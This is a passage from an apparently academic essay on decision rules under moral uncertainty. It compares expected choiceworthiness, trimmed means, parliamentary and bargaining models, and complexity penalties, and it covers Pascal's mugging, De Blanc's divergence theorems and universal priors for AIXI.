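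But certainty is a demanding requirement. MacAskill and colleagues reply that real people would have a vanishingly small credence in their favourite theory, because almost any two versions of a view disagree about something that might come up. Tracy's 98 versions of prioritarianism differ in a few rare cases, so they still count as separate theories, and utilitarianism wins with 2%. A single-act theory with 2% credence could win in the same way if she divided the rest among 98 respectable theories.

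Gustafsson and Torpman also repair two smaller faults in the rule. The first appears when John is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either view, he may sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. They therefore bar him from following whichever of his tied favourites he has violated most recently. The second fault appears when the favourite theory permits two options and the second favourite forbids one of them. There is nothing to lose by avoiding the forbidden option, so Gustafsson and Torpman let less credible theories settle the choice where more credible ones are indifferent.

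According to MacAskill and colleagues, Gustafsson later suggested grouping theories whose scores are comparable. The person would find the group with the most total credence and apply MEC within it. Utilitarianism would then no longer win in Tracy's case if all the versions of prioritarianism were comparable. If no two theories were comparable, each would be its own group and utilitarianism would win again.

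Another rule, My Favourite Option, chooses the act that is most likely to be permissible. It adds up the credence in all the theories that permit an act, so three versions with 20% each give the act 60% if they all permit it, whether or not they count as one theory. But the rule ignores how wrong the other acts might be. Suppose Susan can give a drug to a person, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them, and she is evenly divided on whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. Giving the whole drug to either patient is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Splitting it is slightly wrong on both. Splitting seems the sensible choice, but My Favourite Option rules it out because it is certain to be wrong.

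My Favourite Theory could instead use similarity directly, by scoring each theory as its own credence plus every other theory's credence multiplied by the similarity between the two. With a similarity of 0.9, each of the three versions would score 20 + 18 + 18 = 56, ahead of the rival's 40, if the rival had nothing in common with them. Each version of prioritarianism in Tracy's case would score at least 88, and utilitarianism could match that only if it were nearly identical to them. This score is the same quantity as a species' ordinariness, but here it counts in a theory's favour. Many near relatives are a sign of double counting when each theory on a list starts with equal credence, but a sign of support when the relatives have divided a fixed credence between them.

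### What similarity should measure

*Entropy and Diversity* (2020) leaves open whether to measure similarity between species by genes, function or something else. Two species can have similar diets and very different genes. Moral theories can likewise agree in their verdicts but differ in their stakes and reasons.

Theories influence a choice only through how they score the options, so the obvious way to judge their similarity is to compare their verdicts. An amplification gives the same verdicts as the original theory but multiplies all its stakes by a constant. Suppose the original gives A a lead of 1 over X, and the amplification gives A a lead of a million. If we count them as one theory because their verdicts match, each gets half a theory's weight, and A's average lead is still about 500,000. If we treat them as unrelated because their stakes differ, the amplification gets a full theory's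 weight. Either way, sharing weight at most halves the amplification's millionfold advantage.

Judging how similar theories are by their reasons makes prior hacking easier. A utilitarian and a believer who thinks God wants us to maximise pleasure over pain reach the same verdicts for different reasons. If the different reasons make their theories dissimilar, anyone can add weight to a set of verdicts by inventing several authorities who command us to follow them.

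Ignoring the theories' reasons also creates a problem. Suppose a Kantian, a utilitarian and a believer in divine commands all conclude that the official should keep a promise. Someone convinced by three separate arguments would have more reason to think the promise binding than someone convinced by one argument phrased three ways. Whether the theories share their reasons therefore affects how much credence they should have in total. Once a person's credences reflect this, she needs only the theories' scores to apply MEC.

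Similarity can also change between decisions. Hänni and Popper argue that a rational person's choices must all maximise the same weighted sum of the theories' scores, as long as she learns nothing new about morality. A discount based only on the currently available options can break this condition. Suppose two near-copies each give an act +2, an unrelated theory gives it −3, and all three give refusing 0. On Monday the near-copies give the same scores to every option, so together they count as one theory. The act scores 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, and the person should refuse. On Tuesday she has an extra option, which all three theories rate as terrible, but the near-copies give it different scores. If this lowers their similarity to 0.2, they count as 1.67 theories and have 62.5% of the weight. The same act now scores 0.625 × 2 − 0.375 × 3 = +0.125, and she should do it.

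Measuring similarity once over all possible decisions avoids this, but it fails when near-copies differ only on the act in question. Suppose the official's ordinary theory favours A, and nine exception theories agree with it in 999 choices out of 1,000 but favour X for today's grant. All ten have a similarity of about 0.999, so the discount counts them as roughly one theory and gives each about a tenth of the weight. This limits the group's total influence, but nine tenths of its weight still goes to theories that favour X.

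If she compares the theories only on today's choice, the nine exceptions count as one theory and the ordinary theory as another, so each side gets half the weight. A credence of only about 1 in 101 in the theories on X's side is enough to outweigh the other side if those theories place nearly all their value on X. To favour the ordinary theory over the exceptions, she needs some other difference between them, such as the roughly 40 bits it takes to state each exception.

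## The view that the decision rule should change instead

The remedies discussed so far change how much weight each theory gets but keep the weighted sum. Other remedies leave the credences unchanged and replace the sum with a different decision rule. My Favourite Theory does this, but its verdicts depend on how finely a person divides her theories. More recent proposals take account of many theories while limiting how much a small group of them can affect the decision.

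### When a rule counts as fanatical

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) try to define fanaticism mathematically. Their example is a small firefighting robot that reaches a smoke-filled hallway five minutes before the human crew. In the room on the right, someone has collapsed and will die unless the robot holds back the flames. The room on the left has four registered residents, and there is a 50% chance they are home. The robot can deal with only one room.

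On a utilitarian theory, the left room is better because the robot would save two people there on average. On a deontological theory, the robot has a near-absolute duty to the person in immediate danger. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in the utilitarian theory and 0.01 in the deontological one.

| Room | Utilitarian theory | Deontological theory | MEC | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
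| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 | −1 | −1 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 | −2 | −2 |

The robot goes right under MEC, as the theory with 1% credence recommends, and left under the rules in the last two columns.

To generalise from this case, Szabo and colleagues first define a dominant subset. A subset of theories is dominant under a decision rule if the rule ranks the acts the same way when it considers only that subset as when it considers the whole set, but ranks them differently when it considers only the remaining theories. In the robot's case, the deontological theory is dominant under MEC.

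Dominance is sometimes reasonable. For example, when two theories have equal credence and exactly opposite scores, a third theory with 1% credence can break the tie. Szabo and colleagues find this perfectly reasonable, so they call a rule "fanatical" only if it is always open to dominance. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, whatever the acts and whatever theories a person starts with, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most *k* that would be dominant. A rule is Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, if this is true for every *k* between 0 and one half.

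They prove that MEC is Pascalian. For any set of theories, let *m* be larger than any difference between the acts' expected scores. Then add a theory with credence *k* that ranks the acts in some other order, with gaps of at least *m*/*k* between them. After multiplying by the credence, those gaps are still at least *m*, which is enough to override all the other theories combined.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose lowest score on any theory is highest, is also Pascalian. It doesn't take credence into account, so a new theory that scores every act lower than the existing theories do will determine the choice by itself, however small its credence.

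The proof that MEC is fanatical requires scores of unlimited size. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories already share a scale, so nobody may rescale them. If every theory's values had to be non-negative and add up to 1, MEC would pass their test at every level below one half. It would pass because, if the starting set were a single theory that gave all the value to act A and none to act B, added theories with less than half the credence could never put B ahead. Yet under the same scaling, a single-act theory with 1% credence decided the official's choice among 100 applicants. Both results can hold because a rule passes the test if just one starting set is safe, and the official's set may not be safe.

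### Trimmed means and medians

A few extreme values can distort an average, so statisticians often trim them. Szabo and colleagues adapt this method to theories with different credences. For each act, the *k*-trimmed mean ranks the theories by the score they give it, removes theories from the bottom until removing another would take away more than *k* of the credence, and does the same at the top. It then averages the rest. In the robot's case *k* is 0.1, so the deontological theory is removed for both rooms.

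Trimming as much as possible leaves an act's weighted median, the score with no more than half of the person's credence above it and no more than half below it. The person then picks the act with the highest median.

Szabo and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is not fanatical at any level up to *k* but is fanatical at every level above it. If one theory has at least 1 − *k* of the credence, all the others fall within the trimmed portions, whatever their scores. But a theory with slightly more than *k* can't be trimmed completely, and with large enough scores it can dominate as it would under MEC. The median isn't fanatical at any level below one half, because a theory with more than half the credence always contains the midpoint.

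The median's main drawback, as Szabo and colleagues acknowledge, is that once a theory has more than half the credence, the others make no difference, however much is at stake. The diner with 20% credence that animals matter would eat the meat, even if the animal's loss were a million units instead of a hundred. Under the trimmed mean with *k* at 0.1, she would abstain, because 20% is too much to trim away. Szabo and colleagues suggest that moderate trimming may be the best compromise, but leave the right amount open.

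Trimming works well against a lone single-act theory. If the official uses a *k* of 0.1, trimming removes her 1% theory in favour of applicant X, and applicant A wins. But suppose eleven theories each put all their value on X, and she gives each 1% credence. Trimming removes ten of them, but the eleventh is enough for X to win, by 0.0145 to 0.0134 before dividing by the remaining credence. Someone who gives equal credence to every theory on a list of 100 could get this result just by listing eleven versions of the same odd idea.

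The rule also treats one large theory differently from several small ones. A single theory that favours X and has 10.5% credence is too big to trim, so X wins. If we split the same 10.5% among 21 copies of that theory, trimming removes 20 of them and A wins.

Removing whole theories can even lead the rule to reject an option that every theory prefers. Suppose, in another invented case, that three theories have credences of 10%, 15% and 75%. They score A at 100, 90 and 1, and X at 80, 85 and 0, so all three favour A. For A, the 10% theory gives the top score and is removed, leaving an average of about 15.8. For X, the 15% theory gives the top score but is too big to trim, so no theory is removed and X wins with an average of 20.75. A better rule would remove exactly a tenth of the credence from each end, splitting a theory where necessary. It would respect unanimity, and the number of copies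 would not matter for a fixed total credence.

The median can go wrong when no theory has a majority. In this example each theory's scores run from 0 to 10, and two ordinary theories have 49.5% credence each.

| Act | First ordinary theory | Second ordinary theory | Single-act theory (1%) | MEC | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5.445 | 1 |
| X | 9 | 0 | 10 | 4.555 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.95 | 0 |

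Both ordinary theories rank A above X, and A would win without the single-act theory. But that theory's 1% of credence falls below both ordinary scores for A and above both for X. The median is therefore the lower ordinary score for A and the higher one for X, so X wins. If the ordinary theories were evenly balanced, any credence above zero in the single-act theory would have the same effect. MEC and the 0.1-trimmed mean both get this case right. The median's success in the theorem is therefore a poor guide to how well it works for someone whose credence is widely spread.

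In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) propose adjusting the credences to the situation. The robot is now in a burning hospital in a country under blockade, with a patient in one room and scarce insulin in the other. Saving the insulin is best under utilitarianism only if the blockade continues, and the robot has too little time and computing power to predict that well. They would therefore give utilitarianism less weight when the robot evaluates the insulin room, but not when it evaluates the patient's room.

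If a theory's weight can differ between acts, a broad class of rules that includes MEC can choose an act that every theory ranks below another. Suppose two theories start with equal credence. The first scores the insulin room 10 and the patient's room 8, and the second scores them 2 and 1. If the first theory's weight falls to a tenth for the insulin room, its share of the total weight there becomes 1/11. The insulin room then scores about 2.7 and the patient's room 4.5, although both theories favour the insulin room. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. They don't think the result is necessarily a fault.

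Cutting a theory's weight for a single option could make capture easier, though. Suppose the official has only 0.5% credence in the single-act theory, which favours X, and this is too little for X to win under MEC. If she is unsure how many lives X would save and so cuts the ordinary theory's weight to a tenth for X alone, the single-act theory's share for X rises to about 4.8%. X then wins, and the official funds X's project because of her doubts about it.

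### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom called this a kind of metaphor, didn't think it was exactly correct, and left some details open.

In an ordinary vote, delegates who made up 51% of the total for one theory would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a 10% minority then has something to offer. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so the person never has to act on the unlikely result of a random draw.

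Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop this version, which they call proportional chances voting. In their example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pork pie, 30% in one that counts vertebrates but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a ban on pork. Under My Favourite Theory, she would choose the pie. Linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But the delegates would probably settle on the lentil curry, because none of them strongly objects to it and many strongly object to one of the alternatives.

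A theory doesn't get more delegates for assigning higher stakes, so the parliament limits the influence of high-stakes theories. Splitting a theory into several versions doesn't give it more power either, if its total credence stays the same. Ninety utilitarian delegates have the same power whether they belong to one party or to ten parties of nine. But adding near-copies of a view does bring in more delegates if it increases the view's total credence.

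A single-act theory's influence depends heavily on whether delegates can trade votes across decisions. Bostrom sees such trading as an advantage because delegates of a weak theory can win on the issues they care about most by giving up influence elsewhere. Delegates of a single-act theory care about only one issue, so they can trade away their votes on every other issue without losing anything they value.

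Suppose the official will award 999 more grants, each with one applicant who would save 150 lives, one who would save 50 and 98 who would save 100. The single-act theory has one delegate out of 100, who is indifferent in the later rounds and would vote at random, which would save 100 lives on average instead of 150. The delegates believe each vote has a 1% chance of deciding the result, so if this delegate voted with the majority instead, the expected gain would be half a life per round, or about 500 lives over all the rounds. Giving X today's grant would save at most 100 fewer lives. The other 99 delegates could therefore accept a deal in which X gets the grant and still expect to save many more lives than they would without it.

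Newberry and Ord would normally convene the parliament for one decision at a time, using common sense about what counts as one decision. The delegate for X would then have nothing to trade and would lose by 99 votes to 1. But they point out that separate decisions can add up to a series of choices that every theory considers worse than some other series. Majority votes can also produce cycles, just as rescaling the theories separately for each decision can. Considering a whole life's decisions at once would solve the first problem, but it would be far too complicated and would give single-act theories the most opportunities to trade.

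### Bargaining without a vote

Whether X actually gets the grant depends on how the delegates divide the gains from a deal, which the parliamentary model doesn't specify. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, fill this gap with a formula from the economic theory of bargaining. They drop the voting and choose the option *a* that maximises

$$[u_1(a) - d_1]^{p_1} \times [u_2(a) - d_2]^{p_2} \times \dots \times [u_n(a) - d_n]^{p_n}$$

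Here *u₁*(*a*) is the option's score on the first theory, *p₁* is the credence in that theory, and *d₁* is that theory's score for the disagreement point, which is what would happen if the theories failed to agree. The options include lotteries. This is an asymmetric version of the bargaining solution John Nash published in 1950.

Amplifying a theory by multiplying all its scores by a million multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the best option stays the same. Splitting a theory into exact copies that share its credence doesn't change the best option either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

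If the disagreement point gives each theory its worst result, the formula gives A a 99% chance of the grant and X a 1% chance in the official's single choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the formula produces a lottery like this whenever there are only two serious options and the theories disagree about them. They have doubts about such lotteries. Someone torn between a poverty charity and an animal charity may want to split her donation. Under the formula, a split can be exactly as good as giving the whole sum to one charity chosen by a weighted coin toss, but people who like splitting would rarely accept the coin toss instead.

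The results also change when someone makes several decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a budget to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between two theories. On one, the donation matters far more than the choice about killing and should go to reducing extinction risk, while on the other, not killing matters most. Under the formula, she should toss a coin for each choice if she makes them separately. If she makes them together, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 on both theories.

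For Jenny, the combined version is clearly better. But applying the formula to all 1,000 of the official's grants at once gives results that vary greatly with the disagreement point. These figures are new calculations using three of the disagreement points that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider.

| Disagreement point | X's chance of today's grant |
|---|---|
| Each theory's worst result among plans that can't be improved for one theory without loss to another | 1% |
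| A lottery that lets one theory make every choice, with chances equal to the credences | about 6% |
| Each theory's worst result among all possible plans | 100% |

In the last row, the worst plan on the ordinary theory funds the applicant who would save 50 lives every time, saving 100,000 fewer lives than the best plan. Losing 100 lives by funding X today is a tiny concession by comparison, but on the single-act theory that choice accounts for the whole difference between the best and worst plans. The second row assumes that following the single-act theory would mean making the other 999 choices at random. With about 20,000 other grants instead of 999, the 6% in that row would rise to 100%.

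Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a general condition under which a theory with 1% credence can determine the choice. The condition holds when the disagreement point is much worse than either option according to the main theory, but not much worse than the main theory's preferred option according to the unlikely theory. They conclude that bargaining is somewhat less prone to fanaticism than MEC but not immune, and that no disagreement point is obviously the right one. In 2019 they tentatively preferred a version of MEC that rescales the theories. In the version published in 2024, they considered bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to MEC.

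### Giving each theory a budget

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) base the disagreement point on property rights, in what they call Moral Marketplace Theory. Each theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. If the representatives make no deal, each spends her share as her theory recommends.

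In one example of this approach, Jane is evenly divided between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is bad. If a representative of each theory spent half her savings, one would fund a fertility programme and the other contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both theories value bed nets, though less than their favourite programmes, so the representatives agree to spend everything on nets.

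If the official could divide $1 million among her applicants, the single-act theory would get $10,000 for X and the ordinary theory would control the rest. Many people will find it acceptable for the theory to have influence in proportion to its credence. If she can't divide the grant, each representative holds a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the theory's credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose either running the lottery or choosing the option most likely to win it after the representatives have made their deals. With only one grant to award, the second method gives it to A.

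The danger again comes from combining decisions. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the symmetric form of Nash's formula, which leaves out the exponents. A theory's credence determines what its representative owns, but all representatives count equally in dividing the gains from a deal. In the case with 1,000 grants, the single-act theory's representative then gets X funded for certain, and about 400 other grants would have been enough for that. They say the difference between the two formulas is unimportant for their purposes, but it matters here.

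It also makes the outcome depend on how many versions of each theory there are. If the official divides her 99% credence in the ordinary theory among 99 near-copies, each gets its own representative, and X's chance falls from 100% to about 6%. If she instead divides the 1% for X among several copies, the single-act side gains bargaining power even though her credence in it hasn't changed. Restoring the exponents would fix this, although X's chance would still grow with the number of grants.

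Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a person should combine only as many decisions as she can settle now. Nobody can plan a whole life in detail, so this limit rules out the largest bundles, and it lets Jenny consider her two choices together. But the official can decide today, without knowing who will apply in future, to fund X now and the applicant who would save the most lives in every later round.

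## Whether a complexity penalty can hold on its own

None of these replacement rules keeps unlikely theories out in every case, but MEC with a complexity penalty might do better. In the official's choice among 100 applicants, the penalty left A's lead about ten billion times larger than anything an exception for X could add. But that figure depends on the assumptions that every theory's values add up to 1 and that there is one right language for measuring a theory's length, and A could lose if either is false.

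### Stakes that grow faster than the penalty

In many programming languages you can write 10^100 as 1e100, which is five characters, or 40 bits. An amplification that multiplies all of a theory's stakes by this number therefore has about a trillionth (10^−12) of the theory's weight, ignoring the few bits needed for "multiply". Its stakes are 10^100 times larger, so it adds about 10^88 times as much to an act's expected choiceworthiness as the original theory does.

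Applying the same multiplication to the exception theory that favours X reduces its weight from 10^−12 of the ordinary theory's to 10^−24. But the theory then adds about 10^76 to X's score, far more than A's lead of 0.01.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the same problem for beliefs about the world in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. Yudkowsky writes the number with arrows. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat it, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s in it. Each extra arrow makes the threat only one symbol longer, so the number of lives at stake can grow much faster than the stranger's story loses probability. Yudkowsky points out that the usual measures of complexity count only a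 program's length and ignore the time and memory it needs.

The stranger might instead kill all those people because you paid, just as a rival god might punish you for taking Pascal's wager. This possibility would cancel out the threat only if the two probabilities matched to within about one part in 3↑↑↑3, but the stranger's own words are at least slight evidence for the threat.

### De Blanc's theorem

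De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the trouble is general. In his model, an agent can submit any whole number to an unknown environment, which returns another whole number. The agent has already tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, *k*. The theorem has three conditions:

- The agent considers every computable function that fits the results so far.
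- Each of these functions has a positive probability, and some computable formula gives a positive lower bound on it from the function's program. Solomonoff's prior qualifies, because a function's shortest program can't be longer than the one you already have.
- Utility is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

The expected utility of the new input is

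$$EU(k) = \sum_f p(f)\,U(f(k))$$

where *p*(*f*) is the probability of the function *f* and *U* is utility. Under these conditions the sum doesn't converge, whichever new input the agent considers. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Number all the programs. Let *B*(*x*) be the largest output that any program numbered up to *x* gives for input *k*, leaving out programs that never stop.
2. No computable function can stay above *B*. If *F* did, someone could write a program that works out its own number, *p*, and outputs *F*(*p*). That program is one of those numbered up to *p*, so *B*(*p*) would have to be at least *F*(*p*), which contradicts the assumption.
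3. For each program that sets a record, construct a hypothesis that agrees with every result so far but gives input *k* an outcome with a utility at least as large as the record.
4. A fixed recipe turns the program's number into the hypothesis, so one divided by the hypothesis's probability can't grow faster than some computable function. By step 2, the records exceed that function infinitely often.
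5. Infinitely many terms in the sum are therefore 1 or more in size. A sum can only converge if its terms shrink towards zero.

The records in step 1 are a version of the "busy beaver" numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. A steeper penalty doesn't help, because the theorem covers every prior with a computable lower bound. If each extra bit divided a hypothesis's weight by a million instead of by two, the sum would still diverge.

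De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents like AIXI, which act and observe repeatedly. In this setting, utility depends on the agent's whole sequence of perceptions. If a computable utility function has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the function has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined. This holds however much the agent has already observed. The agent therefore can't use expected utility to choose between any two policies, which is arguably worse than capture, where there is at least a best act.

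De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this result. The first is to let utility depend on the world itself instead of on perceptions. He finds his own assumption that it depends on perceptions questionable, since people care about their families and not only about perceiving them, but he thinks the result may extend to some utility functions that depend on the world too. The second is to use an uncomputable utility function. If a sequence's utility were its Kolmogorov complexity, for example, utility would be unbounded but its expected value would be finite. The third is to consider fewer hypotheses, and the fourth is to bound utility, which he thinks may be the simplest solution.

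### Amplified moral theories

De Blanc's agent has one utility function and is unsure about the world. When the uncertainty is about moral theories, the sum diverges for a much simpler reason that doesn't involve busy beavers. A standard prefix-free code can state the number *n* in about 2 log₂ *n* bits, so the weight of a theory amplified by 10ⁿ falls only in proportion to 1/*n*², while its stakes grow in proportion to 10ⁿ. The terms of the sum therefore keep growing.

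Amplifications may cancel out if every theory has them. If the ordinary theory and the exception theory have the same multiples in the same proportions, each theory's contribution grows by the same factor and A keeps its lead. But this requires both lists of multiples to end, and at about the same point. If the ordinary theory's multiples end at 10^100 and the exception theory's continue to 10^111, X wins. If neither list ends, both totals are infinite and can't be compared.

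A defender of the penalty could deny that amplifications are separate theories. MacAskill and colleagues think they are separate because, in their view, many theories measure choiceworthiness on a shared scale, so one theory's stakes can be exactly a thousand times another's.

Baker argues that simplicity can't then rule amplifications out. We mostly choose between moral theories by asking how plausible their verdicts and explanations are, and a theory shares both with its amplifications. An amplification also introduces no new entities and is just as general as the original theory. So we have little except raw intuition to go on in deciding how high the stakes are. Baker thinks Pascal's mugger is different because the claim that a stranger has godlike powers explains the evidence much worse than the claim that he is lying.

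Baker uses "simplicity" in the ordinary sense. Kolmogorov complexity does penalise the multiplying constant, but the penalty depends on the constant's written length, which has little to do with its size. Writing 8413907 takes seven characters, while the far larger 1e100 takes five. If a theory must specify its position on a shared scale, there is no reason to expect the right factor to be exactly 1, and the penalty may be smaller for an absurdly large round number than for a moderate one with several digits.

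One could also reply that we know these amplifications are false. Under knowledge-first decision theory, a person may ignore any possibility she knows to be false, even if she gives it some credence. Baker doubts that anyone knows that the amplifications are false. Suppose a theory counts as fanatical once its stakes are at least *k* times the normal ones, and someone rejects the version at exactly *k* because it is fanatical. She would very probably also have rejected the version just below *k* as fanatical, and she would have been mistaken about that. On a common account of knowledge, a belief that could so easily have been wrong doesn't count as knowledge.

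### Limiting the stakes

Normalisation removes amplifications completely, because rescaling undoes the multiplication and the extra 40 bits no longer raise the theory's stakes. Millidge's proposal assumes normalised theories, so this objection doesn't affect it. But normalisation also removes real differences in stakes, which is Baker's complaint.

A common ceiling would be less drastic. In the official's case, the exception theory's total could be almost ten billion times the ordinary theory's before X won. So the penalty can work even when the stakes differ greatly, as long as there is some limit to the difference.

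A limit that applies to every theory is hard to justify. According to a utilitarianism that adds up everyone's welfare, each extra happy person makes the world better by the same amount, however many there are already. Baker quotes Bradley Monton's point that we can always imagine one more orphan whom a decision would help, and that this orphan matters as much as the others. Even if someone rejects the theory, its unbounded values stay in the sum unless she gives it zero credence.

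One could instead leave the theories alone and bound how much the person herself responds to their scores. Baker considers a function that changes small scores very little but never rises above 100:

$$U(x) = 100\,\tanh(x/100)$$

In his first example, a person has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory, which gives one act a value of 10 and another a value of 5. The remaining 0.00001 is in a theory that gives the first act 5 and the second 1,000,000. Under MEC the second act scores higher, by about 15 to 10. With the bounded function, the first scores higher, by 9.97 to about 5.

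In his other example, the same function nearly erases a difference that seems to matter. One theory, with 49% credence, gives the first act 100,000 and the second 0. Another, with 51%, gives the first 0 and the second 10,000. The first act has much higher expected choiceworthiness, 49,000 to 5,100. But the function reduces both 100,000 and 10,000 to roughly 100, so the second act wins by 51 to 49.

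Baker also asks why the person should be certain that the bounded rule is correct. If she gives some credence to MEC itself and averages the two rules, high-stakes theories can regain their influence. In the first example, raising 1,000,000 to a billion gives the second act a lead of almost 10,000 under MEC, while the bounded rule's preference for the first act hardly changes. Baker knows of no agreed way to compare the rules. He leaves open one way to stop the regress, which is to say that a person ought to follow the correct decision rule whether or not she is sure of it.

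Wyeth and Hutter require utility functions to be continuous, which also makes each one bounded if there are finitely many possible actions and observations. De Blanc's theorem therefore doesn't apply to their agent. But each function has its own bound, and multiplying a continuous function by 10^100 leaves it continuous. An agent unsure which function was right would still need a limit that covered all of them.

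Infinite stakes are even harder for the penalty to handle. "Infinitely wrong" is a short phrase, so it incurs little penalty, and, as in Doug's case, lowering the credence makes no difference. If an act is infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another, its expected choiceworthiness is undefined. Eddy Keming Chen and Daniel Rubio propose using surreal numbers, which allow infinite quantities to be added and subtracted much like finite ones. Baker replies that this makes the sum well defined but doesn't prevent capture, since a trillionth of an infinite surreal number is still larger than any finite one.

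### The leverage penalty

Robin Hanson suggested a different answer to Pascal's mugging in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If a story puts one person in control of what happens to *N* others, then hardly anyone in that story can be the person in control. The chance of being that person is only about 1 in *N*. A hypothesis with complexity *K* should therefore have a probability of about 2^−*K*/*N*, and the expected number of lives at stake is

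$$N \times \frac{2^{-K}}{N} = 2^{-K}$$

The number of lives has dropped out, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger one.

Levin's measure of complexity gives a similar result, because it divides a program's weight by its running time. If a program needs at least *N* steps to simulate *N* people, its weight is at most 2^−*K*/*N*.

Yudkowsky discussed the main difficulty with such a penalty in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Suppose the stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, or 10 to the power of 10^100, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Someone whose prior that the offer was real was below one in a googolplex apparently has to go on thinking he is a fraud. Overcoming odds of 10^50 to 1 takes about 166 bits of evidence, which is a lot but not impossible. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to 1 takes about 3.3 × 10^100 bits, far more than anyone could get in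 a lifetime. The penalty also seems to apply to the person the stranger is talking to but not to a bystander who hears the same offer, so two people with the same evidence could reach very different conclusions.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still treats extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken as the most promising justification for keeping one's wallet. It grants that even someone with shrinking credences can end up taking some long shots.

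The leverage penalty only partly applies to moral theories. Under a single-act theory, the person is in a very special position, since out of billions of choices only hers matters. But the complexity penalty already covers this, because it counts the bits needed to single out her choice.

Hanson's argument doesn't apply to an amplified theory, which makes everyone's choices matter more without adding people to the world or putting anyone in an unusual position. Penalizing running time doesn't help either, since a computer can multiply by 10^100 almost instantly. One could divide a theory's weight by *k* whenever the theory is amplified by *k*. The sum would then converge, but it would be hard to find a reason for this rule other than that it gives the desired answer.

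### Different languages, different priors

Even if all theories have comparable stakes, someone still has to choose the language for measuring their length. The invariance theorem limits how much this choice matters. For any two universal machines *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every object *x*,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

This is because we can run a program written for *V* on *U* by putting a translator in front of it, and the translator's length is the same for every program. Going from *U* to *V* takes a second translator, and the constant is the length of the longer of the two.

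If the constant is 50 bits, the weights that the two machines give to the same theory can differ by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. If one machine favours the first of two theories and the other favours the second, the odds between the theories can differ by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. At eight bits per character, 50 bits is just over six characters of program text, and a translator between two real programming languages would be far longer.

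This does little harm to prediction. When someone uses Solomonoff's prior to predict a computable sequence of bits, changing the language changes the limit on the number of errors by only a constant, and evidence eventually outweighs the head start a theory gets from a favourable language. In the official's earlier tests, each case multiplied the odds by 1.8, so about 60 cases would outweigh a 50-bit head start. But no test she has run distinguishes an exception theory from the theory it copies, so her evidence never reduces a head start for the exception theory.

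A universal machine can be designed to give the exception theory for X a very short program. On this machine, the program "0" outputs the exception theory, and "1" followed by any other program does what that program does on a normal machine. The new machine is still universal, and every normal program is only one bit longer on it. But the exception theory, which used to take 40 bits more than the ordinary theory, now takes only one bit. It therefore has half of all the weight and easily determines the decision. This resembles Goodman's "grue", which sounds simple to anyone who grew up with the word.

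But no language can do this for everybody. If we count everyone alive as a possible official, there are about 800 billion pairs of an official and one of 100 applicants. An exception needs at least a hundredth of the ordinary theory's weight to overturn A's lead. If every exception is a prefix-free addition to the ordinary theory's program, Kraft's inequality limits their relative weights to a total of 1, so at most 100 of the 800 billion exceptions can reach a hundredth. In other languages the limit may be larger by a constant factor. If that factor were a million, capture would still be possible for only about one pair in 8,000. So the main danger comes from someone who chooses the language after seeing the case.

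### A prior that keeps AIXI to one policy

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much a badly chosen language can harm an agent that acts. They start with any computable policy *π*, a rule that gives the next action after every possible history. It could be as simple as "always do nothing". Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Let *ξ* be the usual mixture of all computable environments, weighted by complexity. They define another environment, *ν*, that behaves exactly like *ξ* as long as the agent follows *π*. After the first departure from *π*, it gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell". They then mix the two:

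$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

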